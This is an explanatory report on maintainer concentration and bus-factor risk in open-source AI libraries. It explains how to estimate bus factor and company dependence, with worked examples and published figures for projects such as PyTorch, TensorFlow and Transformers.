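# Maintainer concentration and bus-factor risk in open-source AI projects

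## What maintainer concentration is and how it affects security

Maintainer concentration is a software project's dependence on very few people, or on a single organisation, for the work that keeps it usable and safe. It is common in open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change under a public licence. Much of the code that developers use to train, run and connect AI models is open source. A large company's product can therefore depend on a library that one person maintains in their spare time. The risk is usually described by the bus factor (or truck factor), the smallest number of people whose departure would put a project in serious trouble.

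### How a library reaches its users

A library is code that other programs use so that their developers don't have to write it themselves. Its source files and the project's full history are kept in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. The history consists of commits, which are recorded sets of changes, each with an author and a date. Anyone can propose a change. Someone with the necessary rights then reads it, which is called review, and either rejects it or accepts it into the main code, which is called merging.

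A merged change still has to be packaged and published before it reaches users. In the Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow*, the developer describes the package in a configuration file, runs a tool that builds the distribution files, and uploads them to a package registry, a public service from which people install software. Python's registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Many projects automate the building, signing and uploading with a release pipeline. The pipeline often logs in with a token, a digital key that lets its holder act as a person or program without a password.

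Users therefore run the copy on the registry, and nothing in these basic steps forces that copy to match the code that reviewers read. They also run packages they didn't ask for, because most packages have dependencies, which are other packages they need to work, and those have dependencies of their own. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) mapped 718,750 packages on PyPI in February 2026 and found about 2.07 million dependencies among them. A flaw in an indirect dependency can reach programs whose developers have never heard of that package.

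### Maintainers, core developers and the bus

In this report, a maintainer is anyone who can accept changes to a project or publish its releases. PyPI uses the word more narrowly, for a collaborator who can upload releases, and gives wider management rights to an "Owner". Core developers are the few people who do most of the work, whether or not they can publish releases. A host company is a company that governs a project and employs most of its core developers.

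In June 1994, Michael McLay of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology attended a meeting where the main objection to Python, which most AI libraries now use, was its reliance on its creator, Guido van Rossum. He raised this concern on Python's mailing list in *If Guido was hit by a bus?* (McLay, 1994). McLay expected that someone else would carry the language on, but the managers at the meeting also wanted to know who owned Python. Many such managers thought a commercial vendor was safer than a research project, since a researcher can change jobs or lose interest. Their concerns therefore included control and backing as well as dependence on one person's knowledge.

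*Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev et al., 2022) credits James Coplien, who writes about how software teams organise themselves, with defining the bus factor as the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a bus before a project stalls. Other writers use "incapacitated" or "abandoned" where Coplien uses "stalled", so two people can correctly report different bus factors for the same project. The bus stands for any reason a developer might stop working on the project, such as a new job or a baby.

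Businesses have long known this problem as key-person risk, and they insure against it. If a vital employee dies or falls seriously ill, the policy pays the firm a fixed sum, which can cover lost profits and the search for a successor. Such insurance is poorly suited to open source. When a volunteer stops, the people who suffer are mostly users with no contract and no policy, and a payment would not quickly give them someone who understands the code.

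### Knowledge, publishing authority and money

A project can depend on a few people for three things: knowledge of the code, the authority to publish it, and the money that pays for the work. Shardline, a small hypothetical library that splits large AI models across several processors, shows how a project can have one of these dependencies without the others.

Asha wrote most of Shardline and is the only person who understands its scheduler. Ben helped in the first month, registered the name on PyPI, and has since moved to another field, but still has the only account that can upload a release. A start-up called Norrell pays Asha's salary and rents the machines that run the tests.

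If Asha leaves, Ben can still publish releases, but he will soon have no new work worth releasing. If Ben loses the phone that generates the login codes, Asha can still write a security fix but can't release it under the name users install. If Norrell closes, Asha and Ben can still write and publish code, but Asha needs another job and the tests stop running. Someone who looked only at Shardline's commits would see the project's dependence on Asha but miss its dependence on Ben and Norrell.

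Methods that estimate the bus factor from commit history can miss people whose knowledge doesn't show up in commits. Jabrayilzade and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer who hardly writes code but reviews other people's and leads discussions, and who may know more about the project than anyone else.

Ben's position is common in real projects. *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), a study of 5,874 repositories behind heavily used packages in sixteen package managers, found 1,414 packages with little or no maintenance and exactly one account holding publishing rights. The person who reported a flaw in such a package, or a passing contributor, can write a fix that never reaches the people who install it. Linux distributions have packagers who patch software without waiting for its developers. Registries such as PyPI and npm have no equivalent role, because each package name belongs to whoever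 registered it.

The obvious remedy is to give more people the right to publish, but each added account is another that can be stolen. Suppose, using invented figures, that each publishing account has a 5 per cent chance in a year of becoming unusable and a 2 per cent chance of being stolen, that these events are independent, and that any one account can publish alone. Going from one account to two reduces the chance that the project cannot publish from 5 per cent to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. It also raises the chance that at least one account is stolen from 2 per cent to 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4 per cent.

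A different measure, the publishing threshold, describes exposure to theft. It is the smallest number of credentials someone would need to publish a release, taking into account any power to bypass the rules. In both cases above, the threshold is one. Requiring two people to approve each release raises it, provided no administrator can switch the requirement off, but simply adding people does not.

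### Four routes from concentration to harm

Maintainer concentration most plainly harms security when a flaw is discovered and nobody is left to fix it. Someone has to read the report, understand the code, write the fix and release it, and users remain exposed if any of these steps is missed. *Weekend at Bernie's* classed a repository as dead if its owner had formally archived it, or if outsiders had reported problems or proposed changes within the past year and nobody with the power to act had done anything. It found that 12.1 per cent of repositories were dead, and 8.1 per cent (37 of 458) on PyPI. The test is cautious because it did not count inactivity alone, and a forty-line utility may need no further work. Across the whole set, 110 published security advisories listed no repaired version.

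An unmaintained package can also cause security problems without containing a flaw itself. Suppose it accepts only version 2 of a dependency, and a serious flaw in that dependency is fixed only in version 3. Every program that installs the package then stays on the vulnerable version because nobody is around to change the line that sets the version requirement.

An attacker who obtains a publisher's password or token can upload a malicious version under the trusted name, even if the code has no flaws and its maintainers are active. The attacker doesn't need to understand the library, and users who update automatically will install the malicious version. A project with many maintainers may be no safer than a project with one if each publisher can release alone, although colleagues improve the odds that somebody notices. Rightful owners can also cause trouble through their control over what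 is published. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (Yehudi, Goble and Jay, 2023) describes the left-pad incident, in which busy commercial sites could not update their code after the owner of an eleven-line package withdrew it from npm.

An attacker may also ask for access and get it. A sole maintainer who is tired and behind on the work has good reason to welcome a newcomer who sends good changes for months, and to give that person the right to merge changes and later to publish releases, with nobody else there to object. Someone using the name Jia Tan gained access this way and placed a hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. This risk makes the first problem harder to solve, because the standard advice to an overstretched maintainer is to find help.

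The remaining route is the loss of funding. When a sponsor changes its strategy, is bought or runs out of money, the developers it pays go elsewhere, perhaps all in the same week. Yehudi and colleagues list the end of grant funding and the departure of a sole maintainer as typical reasons for software to lapse. A project with twenty active core developers appears to have a high bus factor, but if one company pays all twenty, a single decision can remove them. Users notice nothing at first because the last release still works. The harm comes with the next serious flaw, and by then the project is on the first route.

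The licence allows others to start a fork, a separately maintained copy, but a fork does not inherit the original's name on the registry, so each user has to find out about it and switch. Replacement funding is not easy to arrange either. Tsakpinis and colleagues examined 730 especially influential PyPI packages and found that 96.6 per cent gave some way to contact their maintainers, but only 33.6 per cent linked to a donation page.

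### What is particular to AI libraries

All four routes exist for any open-source software. Some AI libraries have features that make one or another of them worse.

The damage a compromised library can do depends partly on what it can access. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through a single interface, so it handles an access key for each company. Malicious code in such a library can collect all of those keys at once, along with anything else stored on the machine. Tsakpinis and colleagues list LiteLLM beside XZ Utils among the incidents that show how problems in one package spread to the packages that depend on it.

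Hardware requirements can also concentrate maintenance among a few people. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft created, spreads the training of a model over many graphics processors, and some faults in such software appear only when hundreds of processors run together. A volunteer can read the code and suggest a repair, but cannot test it at that scale without access to a cluster that costs more than most people earn. Whoever pays for the machines therefore largely decides who can learn to maintain such a project. The right to fork it is less useful than the right to fork a text-processing tool that runs on any laptop.

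AI projects can also gain users within weeks, but it takes longer to build trust between maintainers and set up the arrangements that protect a mature project, such as a second reviewer or a plan for handing over the accounts. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, began in October 2022 as the side project of one developer, Harrison Chase, and had a large following by the next spring.

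### How common single-maintainer packages are

Tsakpinis and colleagues provide the best current figure for Python, finding that 311 of the 730 most influential packages on PyPI (42.6 per cent) have a single maintainer.

"Influential" has a precise meaning here. Each package has a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its commits and its handling of reported issues over the previous 90 days. The researchers simulated raising every score to 10, and separately lowering every score to 0. A package's impact is the change in its own score multiplied by the number of packages that depend on it, directly or through others, with the package itself included:

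impact of *p* = (change in *p*'s score) × (number of packages that rely on *p*)

They then took packages from the top of each ranking until these accounted for 80 per cent of the total. The two lists together contained 730 packages, about 0.1 per cent of PyPI.

The 42.6 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The researchers counted one maintainer for any repository owned by a personal GitHub account, even if the owner had given several other people the right to merge. For a repository owned by an organisation, they counted the organisation's associated members, which must greatly overstate the number of maintainers. The 730 packages have 31,930 associated individuals in total, so the 419 packages with more than one maintainer would average about 75 each, and few libraries have nearly that many. Some of those 419 surely depend on one person too. The count is also based on who owns the repository,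 which may differ from who can publish the package on PyPI, as with Shardline.

JavaScript packages show a similar pattern. Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security (2025), used data from ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source packages. About 7 million of its 11.8 million projects had one maintainer, and the number was unknown for another 4 million. Most of those projects have hardly any users, but about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads in a month also had a single maintainer. The pattern changed only among the ten packages with more than a billion downloads, nine of which had several maintainers. Bressers also found that about 900,000 people maintained more than 4 million single-maintainer npm packages, an average of over four each, so one departure or stolen account can affect several packages at once.

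Neither count separates AI libraries from other packages, and neither shows that a package with one maintainer is about to fail. Yehudi and colleagues followed 38 open-source projects, many of them scientific, for about a year. Their staffing and funding varied widely, yet none was abandoned and only one began a planned shutdown. The sample was small and the period short. The researchers also noticed that the same number could mean quite different things in different projects, and they advise against ranking projects by any single measure.

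## How to calculate a project's bus factor

Nobody can measure a bus factor directly without waiting for people to leave, so every published figure is an estimate, usually based on the commit history. The simplest method counts each contributor's commits, and a more elaborate one works out who wrote each file. The two can give different results for the same project because the people who have been most active recently may not be the ones who know the old code best.

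### Counting commits

The commit-share method counts contributors from most commits to fewest until their combined commits reach half of the project's total. The number of contributors counted is the bus factor. If four people made 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent of a project's commits, the bus factor is 2, because the top contributor made less than half and the top two together made 75 per cent.

The 50 per cent threshold is only a convention. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the same project would have a bus factor of 3. The method also gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new scheduler, and it can never return zero, even if everyone on the list left years ago.

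CHAOSS, a project that writes standard definitions for measures of open-source communities, now calls the same calculation the *Contributor Absence Factor* instead of "Bus Factor". Its worked example has eight contributors with 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions. Half of the total is 1,237.5 and the top two contributors made 1,433, so the bus factor is again 2. CHAOSS also allows the calculation to be used for issues, comments or documentation, and suggests repeating it at regular intervals.

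The definition doesn't specify a time period, so two people can follow it correctly and get different answers. openCode, a German platform for public-sector software, has a *Contributor Absence Factor* check with an example setting of six months and a minimum of 2. openCode describes the factor as the number of people who can leave safely, which is one fewer than the number whose departure would harm the project. If a factor of 2 means that losing two people would harm the project, a reader who uses openCode's description will think the project is safer than it is.

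### Counting authored files

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, started from the files that exist today and tried to work out who could maintain each one. For every developer and every file they calculated a degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer made to the file, and AC (acceptances) is the number made by everyone else. Other people's changes lower the score, but the natural logarithm (ln) makes each further change lower it by less than the one before. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

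A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 per cent of the highest score for that file. A file can therefore have several authors. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after comparing the results for 120 files with Git's record of who last changed each line.

Suppose A created a file and has made ten changes to it, and B has made five. B's score is 3.293 + 0.82 − 0.77, or 3.34, which just passes the minimum. A's is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.64 − 0.58, or 5.46. B's score is only 61 per cent of A's, so B isn't an author. If B had made nine changes instead of five, B would score 4.00 against A's 5.29, or 76 per cent, so the file would have two authors.

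Next, the program removes the person who is an author of the most files and counts the files that still have at least one author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author. The bus factor is the number of people removed.

Suppose A alone wrote six of a project's ten files, B wrote three and C wrote one. Removing A leaves only four files with an author, fewer than half, so the program stops and the bus factor is 1.

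If B becomes a co-author of two of A's files, A is still an author of six files and B is now an author of five. Removing A leaves six files that still have an author, so the program also removes B. Only C's file then has an author, and the bus factor rises from 1 to 2.

Always removing the top author is a shortcut, and it may miss a smaller group whose loss would do the same damage. Avelino and colleagues used it because an earlier method that searched for the exact answer could handle only about 30 developers. Of the 133 popular GitHub projects they examined, 34 per cent had a bus factor of 1 and 31 per cent had a bus factor of 2. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 1,932 projects and found that 57 per cent had a bus factor of 1.

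### How accurate the estimates are

Avelino and colleagues asked the projects' own developers about their 2016 results and got usable replies from 62 projects. Where the reply was clear, 84 per cent agreed at least partly with the list of main developers. Only 53 per cent agreed, even partly, that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most who disagreed said that others could take over, and two of the projects had already lost their main author and carried on. The method is evidently better at identifying the main developers than at predicting what happens when they leave.

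Jabrayilzade and colleagues summarise a 2017 comparison in which Mívian Ferreira and colleagues tested several algorithms on 35 open-source projects. The authorship method performed slightly better than one by Valerio Cosentino and colleagues, which uses each person's share of the changes to each file. All the algorithms did worse on projects with high bus factors. The researchers had shown developers the authorship method's results and asked whether they agreed, which may have given that method an advantage.

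*Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis* (Lisan and Norris, 2024) tested Cosentino's method on scientific software, using both commits and lines changed. It also tested a method by Peter Rigby and colleagues that assigns each line to the last person who changed it. Lisan and Norris asked the lead developers how many key developers each project had, and how many it could lose and still continue successfully. They received replies from four projects.

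| Project | Key developers | Losses it could survive | Cosentino, commits | Cosentino, changed lines | Rigby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypre | 17 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 |
| NWChem | 4 | 2 | 7 | 13 | no result |
| PETSc | 7 | 4 | no result | 28 | no result |
| LAMMPS | 4 | no answer | no result | 23 | no result |

Lisan and Norris concluded that changed lines are a better basis than commits for calculating a bus factor. For Hypre, changed lines gave 10 and commits gave 5, and they compared both with the project's 17 key developers. But a bus factor is the number of developers whose loss would cause trouble, which can be smaller than the number of key developers. If Hypre could survive three losses, its bus factor is about 4, and the commit count is closest. For NWChem, the commit count is closer by either standard, although its top-ranked developer wasn't among those the lead developer named.

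Some of the high figures result from the methods themselves. Cosentino's method counts everyone with at least half of an equal share of the knowledge. In a project with 1,000 contributors, that threshold is 0.05 per cent, and each casual contributor lowers it for everyone else. Rigby's method tries random groups of developers until it finds one whose loss leaves half of the files abandoned, and two runs on the same directories gave different results. To save time, Lisan and Norris tried 10 groups of each size instead of the original 1,000. With so few tries, the program can easily miss a small group that meets this condition and report a larger one.

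Changing the authorship formula can affect the result even more. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) kept the removal steps but scored authorship by lines added, file size and the time since a developer's last change. They got bus factors of 604 for the Linux kernel and 455 for the web framework Rails, compared with 57 and 9 in the 2016 study. Both projects had grown, and the 2016 study left out Linux's hardware drivers, but growth can hardly explain a fiftyfold rise for Rails.

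### What working engineers said

Jabrayilzade and colleagues also surveyed 269 engineers. In the previous year, 63 per cent had worked on at least one project they felt was at high risk of reaching a bus factor of zero. Only 19 per cent had ever worked on a project where anyone told them the bus factor. The engineers ranked commits as the most important way of creating and sharing knowledge about a project, followed by code reviews and then issues (the reports and requests people file on a project's page).

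Most also thought that a project would be in trouble before 20 per cent of its files lost their maintainers. Under the authorship method, the threshold is more than 50 per cent. In the ten-file project where B shares two of A's files, losing A leaves four files without an author, so lowering the limit to 20 per cent reduces the bus factor from 2 back to 1.

The researchers then built a version that includes code reviews and meetings as well as commits, and gives older contributions less weight, so that each loses half its weight in about five months. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, its estimates differed from the engineers' own by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for the original authorship method, a small improvement for a lot of extra data. Both errors are large for deciding whether a project has one key person or three, though much of the error came from large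 projects, where the engineers themselves gave very different numbers.

In interviews, engineers said that teams of fewer than six to eight people usually already know their bus factor. Some warned that a high figure can create false confidence, and that publishing a list of key engineers can make others feel undervalued. The researchers advise against treating any tool's result as final.

### What Scorecard's contributor check measures

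OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, runs Scorecard, an automated tool that grades a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Its Contributors check counts companies and is not a bus factor, though the two are easy to confuse. Full marks require contributors from at least three companies in the last 30 commits, with at least five commits each. Scorecard takes the employer from the "Company" field on a GitHub profile, which users can fill in with any text.

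A library with three developers at three companies could therefore get full marks while one with forty core developers at a single company scores badly. The check does give some indication of who pays for the work. OpenSSF leaves it out of its weekly scan of a million projects to reduce data requests, so many published scores don't include it.

### Errors in the commit record

Both methods assume that the name on a commit belongs to one person, and that this person understands the change. Git identifies people by whatever name and email address their computer supplies, so a developer with a work laptop and a home laptop may appear twice. Avelino and colleagues found in their 2019 study that a median of 11 per cent of a project's developer identities were duplicates. If the people with 45 and 15 per cent in the first example are the same person, that person made 60 per cent of the commits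 and the bus factor is 1. Automatic matching can also merge different people. The 2016 program merged names that differed by a single character, which would turn Jon Li and Jan Li into one developer.

Commits made by bots should be excluded from the count. Many projects use a bot to update their dependencies, and it may commit more often than anyone on the team. If people made 100 commits and a bot made 120, the bot has more than half of the total, so the commit-share method gives a bus factor of 1 by counting only the bot.

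Code from elsewhere can make the bus factor too low or too high. A developer who copies another project's library into the repository appears to have written all of it. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had the reverse problem because thousands of outsiders had added short installation recipes. Avelino and colleagues calculated a bus factor of 250 with the recipes and 2 without them. When a project moves to GitHub without its history, whoever uploads the files is credited with creating them. For their 2019 study, Avelino and colleagues discarded 677 of 3,000 repositories because more than half of the files in each had arrived in fewer than 20 early commits. The same test is worth running on any AI library that a company developed privately before releasing it.

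The 2016 formula handles old authorship especially poorly because a developer's score doesn't fall with time. If developer A created a file, made ten changes and left, developer B would have to make 26 changes before A stopped counting as an author. A developer of Kivy, a Python library for building apps, told the researchers that their analysis was "biased on capital (existing files) rather than activity (current commits)". In two of the 13 JetBrains projects, the method identified a key developer who hadn't committed for over a year and a half. Cury and Avelino's formula subtracts points for absence, and a year away removes about three times as many points as creating the file adds.

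It is also hard to tell when someone has left. In 2019 Avelino and colleagues tested several limits on how long a core developer could go without committing before being counted as gone. A six-month limit would have wrongly counted 41 per cent of them as gone at some point, and a one-year limit would have done so for 18 per cent. Automation can also hide a real departure. *chaoss metrics in 2026* (2026) describes maintainers whose names keep appearing in the record after they have left, because they set the repository to merge automatically any change that passes the tests.

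Bus-factor calculations often leave out reviewers. In a third of the projects that Ferreira and colleagues studied, some key people contributed mainly through work that the repository doesn't record. OpenSSF's Scorecard has a separate check for code review, which doesn't count AI reviews because they don't show that a second person understands the change.

### PostgreSQL's bus factor of 2

The name on a commit may also be that of the person who merged the work rather than the person who wrote it. On GitHub, a maintainer can combine all the commits in a proposed change into one, which may put several people's work under one name. Other projects take changes by email, and a maintainer commits them.

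This probably explains why PostgreSQL, a large and long-established database, had a surprisingly low bus factor of 2 in figures HackerNoon (2026) published for six open-source databases. MySQL and SQLite also scored 2, MariaDB and Redis scored 5, and MongoDB scored 7. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) describes the JetBrains tool used to calculate these figures in March 2026, which works from version-control history. In the tool's simulation, PostgreSQL lost none of its six top-level directories when its top developer left, but lost five when the next one left too.

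The article takes this to mean that PostgreSQL risks stalling if two people leave, and doesn't examine why the figure is so low. PostgreSQL's contributors send their changes to a mailing list. A small group of committers then commits them, traditionally under the committer's own name, and credits the writer in the commit message. A program that reads only the author field therefore credits the committer with other people's work. Routine edits, such as changing the year in every copyright notice, further inflate the committers' totals. The directories are also very broad, since one of them, "src", holds nearly all of the database server's code.

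Analysts can check this by reassigning each commit to the people credited in its message and rerunning the calculation. If the result rises sharply, the original bus factor of 2 mostly reflected who commits the changes. That still shows who has authority over the code, but not who knows it. SQLite's bus factor of 2 is much more credible because a handful of people write nearly all of it and rarely accept outside code.

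### Commits written by AI agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code can edit files, run tests and commit the result. Some commit from their own account, but many use the developer's. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,226 GitHub repositories and found that about 6 per cent of commits between June 2025 and August 2026 carried the signature of one of five agents. The true share must be higher, because developers can switch the signatures off and the five agents did not include OpenAI's Codex, whose commits the researchers' rules couldn't identify. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) had the same problem because Codex doesn't sign its commits. The *Agent or Human?* sample also excluded repositories created after March 2020, which include most libraries written for language models.

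Filtering out bot accounts removes few of the commits made by AI agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to October 2025, but searching for its account alone would have found only 28,154 of them (3.3 per cent). Most of the others had a searchable marker in the commit message. Agents' commits that carry no signature are harder to find. When Horikawa and colleagues hid the signatures and tried to recognise agents' commits by their content, only a third of the commits their best detector flagged were by an agent.

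An agent with its own account looks like another contributor and can raise the bus factor. If an agent uses a developer's account, its work counts toward that person's total, whether or not they read the code. Review records also become misleading. According to *chaoss metrics in 2026*, when a lone maintainer checks and merges an agent's work, they seem to have approved their own change if the agent used their account, and to be an independent reviewer if it used its own.

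Cury and Avelino tried to estimate how code copied from ChatGPT affects the bus factor. They found files whose developers had linked to a ChatGPT conversation, and calculated that on average 39 per cent of the code was copied. They then took 24 popular projects and deducted 39 per cent of the lines each developer had added to randomly selected files, varying the selection from 10 to 50 per cent of the files. The bus factor changed in 87 of 120 runs and fell in 86 of those, typically by two people. A fall was to be expected because the simulation gave developers no credit for copied lines. The simulation also applied the same rate to everyone, whereas in a real project one developer may use agents for everything and another not at all, which could change the ranking of developers much more.

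*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that no such adjustment can work. Authorship used to be evidence of understanding because people generally had to think about code to write it. Someone who merges an agent's code may understand all of it or none, and the commit looks the same either way. Wheeler concludes that all authorship measures are now invalid and that projects need to test understanding directly, for instance by asking developers to predict how the system will behave or to find where a change belongs.

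The argument is sound for code that nobody read, but Wheeler has no data on how common such code is, and many maintainers do read what they merge. The problem affects high bus factors most, because ten people can each have merged code that none of them could repair. A low bus factor is still a warning, but it may still be too high. If one person merged everything and read little of it, there may be nobody who understands the project.

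### A procedure

The following steps take an afternoon for a medium-sized library. Avelino and colleagues have published their program for calculating the authorship scores.

1. Choose the period. Use the last twelve months for commit shares, and repeat the count for the year before to see which way the project is moving. Use the full history for authorship, because old files still need someone to maintain them.
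2. Clean the data. Merge duplicate identities, and check the twenty most active names by eye. Remove bots, generated files, copied-in libraries and collections of small plug-ins. Restore credit to co-authors named in commit messages, and mark the commits that agents signed. If more than half of the files arrived in the first few commits, don't rely on the authorship result.
3. Take out anyone who has left before the count begins. A year without a commit is a reasonable limit if nothing else is known. In the first ten-file example, if A has already gone, only four files have an author and the bus factor is 0, where the published method would give 1.
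4. Run both methods. Run the authorship method a second time with a limit of 20 per cent of files in place of 50.
5. Repeat the calculation for the modules that matter. Lisan and Norris found a steep fall in one main directory of Spack, a package manager for supercomputers, that didn't show up in the figure for the whole project.
6. Show the names to a maintainer and ask who is missing. For each important module, look for a second person who has found and fixed a difficult bug there. This is better evidence of understanding than any number of merged commits.

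The result should be a range, with the bus factor of the weakest module beside it. If Asha made 48 per cent of Shardline's commits in the past year, and a volunteer who mostly corrects the documentation made 27 per cent, the commit-share method gives 2. If Asha is also the only author of 70 per cent of the files, the authorship method gives 1 with either limit. The entry for Shardline should then read "1 to 2 overall, 1 for the scheduler (Asha)", and anyone whose product needs the scheduler should plan for 1.

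## How to measure a library's dependence on one company

A bus factor counts people regardless of who employs them. MITRE's *Low-Maintenance Projects and Contributor Risk* recommends assessing companies separately, because a project with many contributors may still be at risk of abandonment or a change of licence if they all work for one organisation.

### Share, elephant factor and Herfindahl index

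The simplest measure is the host company's share of commits. If its employees made 600 of a project's 1,000 commits, the share is 60 per cent. The share doesn't show who made the other 400, which could come from one rival that knows the code well enough to take over or from forty companies that each fixed a few bugs.

The elephant factor is the smallest number of companies whose employees made half of the commits. CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor* applies the eight numbers from its example for individual contributors to companies, and the answer is again 2. A low figure means that the project depends on few companies. CHAOSS's introduction states the reverse, although its arithmetic is correct. openCode's *Elephant Factor* check interprets the figure correctly, and its example requires at least two companies over six months. The measure doesn't show how large the leading company's share is, because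 a project scores 1 whether its host made 51 or 99 per cent of the commits.

The Herfindahl index uses every company's share. Competition authorities use it to judge how concentrated a market is. To calculate it, square each share and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H, the sum of the companies' squared shares of the work, gives more weight to large shares. If one company does all the work, H is 1. If four companies each do a quarter, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The inverse, 1/H, is then 4, which is why economists call it the effective number of companies. With shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, H is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54, and the effective number is 1.9. Three companies contribute, but the work is slightly more concentrated than if two had split it equally.

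All three measures depend on whether volunteers are counted. Asha made 48 per cent of Shardline's commits last year. If she is the only paid contributor, her employer Norrell accounts for 48 per cent of all commits but 100 per cent of paid commits. Counting everyone suggests that 52 per cent of recent work came from people who don't need Norrell's money. The share of paid commits shows that no other company is funding the work.

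### PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers up to 2022

In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured three of the most widely used AI libraries. PyTorch, from Meta, and TensorFlow, from Google, are frameworks for building and training neural networks. Transformers, from the start-up Hugging Face, lets developers download trained models and adapt them. From a list of 184 open-source AI projects, the researchers chose the three company-hosted ones with the most contributors.

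The study collected every commit up to 12 September 2022, a cutoff chosen because Meta gave PyTorch to a foundation that month. It merged duplicate identities, removed bots and left out anyone with fewer than five commits. That left 738 developers for PyTorch, 1,172 for TensorFlow and 174 for Transformers, whom the study then assigned to employers.

| | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
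| Host company | Meta | Google | Hugging Face |
| Companies contributing | 66 | 167 | 75 |
| Host's share of company commits | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| Host's share of all commits (approx.) | 78% | 73% | 81% |
| Host's share of companies' net lines | 84% | 34% | 94% |
| Elephant factor, commits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant factor, net lines | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Effective companies, commits | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Effective companies, net lines | 1.4 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
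| Bus factor, commits | 43 | 78 | 5 |
| Bus factor, net lines | 22 | 34 | 4 |

Osborne and colleagues published the company shares and the bus factors, and the other measures can be calculated from their data. The shares of 84, 85 and 91 per cent leave out volunteers and people whose employer the researchers couldn't identify. Those people made about 7 per cent of PyTorch's commits, 14 per cent of TensorFlow's and 11 per cent of Transformers'. Including them lowers the hosts' shares to roughly 78, 73 and 81 per cent.

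The table is historical, covering each project from its start to a date before the release of ChatGPT. Osborne and colleagues note that Meta's contributions to PyTorch fell after the project moved to a foundation, while those of chip makers rose. For more recent activity, the Linux Foundation's LFX Insights site ranks the organisations contributing to a project over a chosen period. Its rankings count all recorded activity, not only commits, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 shares.

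### The index for PyTorch

The host's share alone is enough to estimate the index to within a narrow range. Meta's share of 0.84 contributes 0.84², or 0.706, to H. The other companies account for the remaining 0.16. If that is spread over very many companies, their squares add almost nothing and H stays at about 0.706. If it all belongs to one company, H rises by 0.16², or 0.026, to 0.731. The effective number of companies is therefore between 1.37 and 1.42.

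Quansight, a software consultancy, made 5 per cent of the commits to PyTorch, Nvidia 3 per cent and Microsoft 2 per cent, while AMD, Google, Intel and IBM made about 1 per cent each. The squares of these shares add only 0.004 to H, so H is about 0.71. Sixty-six companies contributed, but development was about as concentrated as if 1.4 companies had contributed equally.

When one company is this dominant, the index adds little information beyond the host's share. It is more useful when no company has a majority, as with TensorFlow's lines of code.

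### Commits and lines can disagree

Google made 85 per cent of the company commits to TensorFlow but contributed only 34 per cent of the net lines. Nvidia contributed 15 per cent of the lines, Intel 12 and IBM 9. Google and Nvidia together contributed just under half, so the elephant factor by lines is 3. Counting lines instead of commits lowers the Herfindahl index (H) to about 0.17, which raises the effective number of companies from 1.4 to about six.

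These figures could have supported calling TensorFlow in 2022 either a Google project or a broad industry effort. The commit figure is probably closer to the truth. Most of the outside companies that contributed many lines were hardware makers. A chip maker can add thousands of lines to support its own processors in a handful of commits, and its engineers may know little about the rest of the library. If Google had left, Intel could have maintained the Intel-specific code, but someone else would have needed to learn the core.

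Counting net lines also undervalues code cleanup. If "net" means lines added minus lines deleted, an engineer who replaces 1,000 lines with 400 better ones scores minus 600. The company that maintains the core is likely to do much of this cleanup.

Removing bots may have lowered Google's measured share too. Osborne and colleagues discarded 38,503 TensorFlow commits, 28 per cent of the total, as the work of bots. Google develops much of TensorFlow in an internal repository and copies the changes to GitHub, where many appear under an automated account instead of an employee's name. The discarded commits probably included many of these. If they were all Google's, its share of company commits would be about 90 per cent. An analyst should therefore check whose work a bot is publishing before removing its commits.

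CHAOSS suggests several other measures, including each organisation's share of reviews, merges and contributors, and the companies represented in a project's governing bodies. Reviews and merges are especially worth checking because they show who can accept a change.

### Working out who employs whom

The calculation takes minutes, but finding out where contributors work takes much longer. The usual method is to read the employer from the email address on each commit. This method identified an employer for 37 per cent of PyTorch's contributors, 49 per cent of TensorFlow's and 9 per cent of Transformers'. Many of the rest use a personal address or GitHub's privacy setting, and some are volunteers.

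Osborne and colleagues filled the gaps by checking GitHub profiles and searching the web, which took up to ten minutes per person. When they compared the automatic labels with their own, they found that the automatic method had correctly labelled 92 per cent of TensorFlow's commits and 84 per cent of PyTorch's, but only 39.5 per cent of Transformers'. An automatic dashboard might therefore work well for a Google project but badly for a start-up's.

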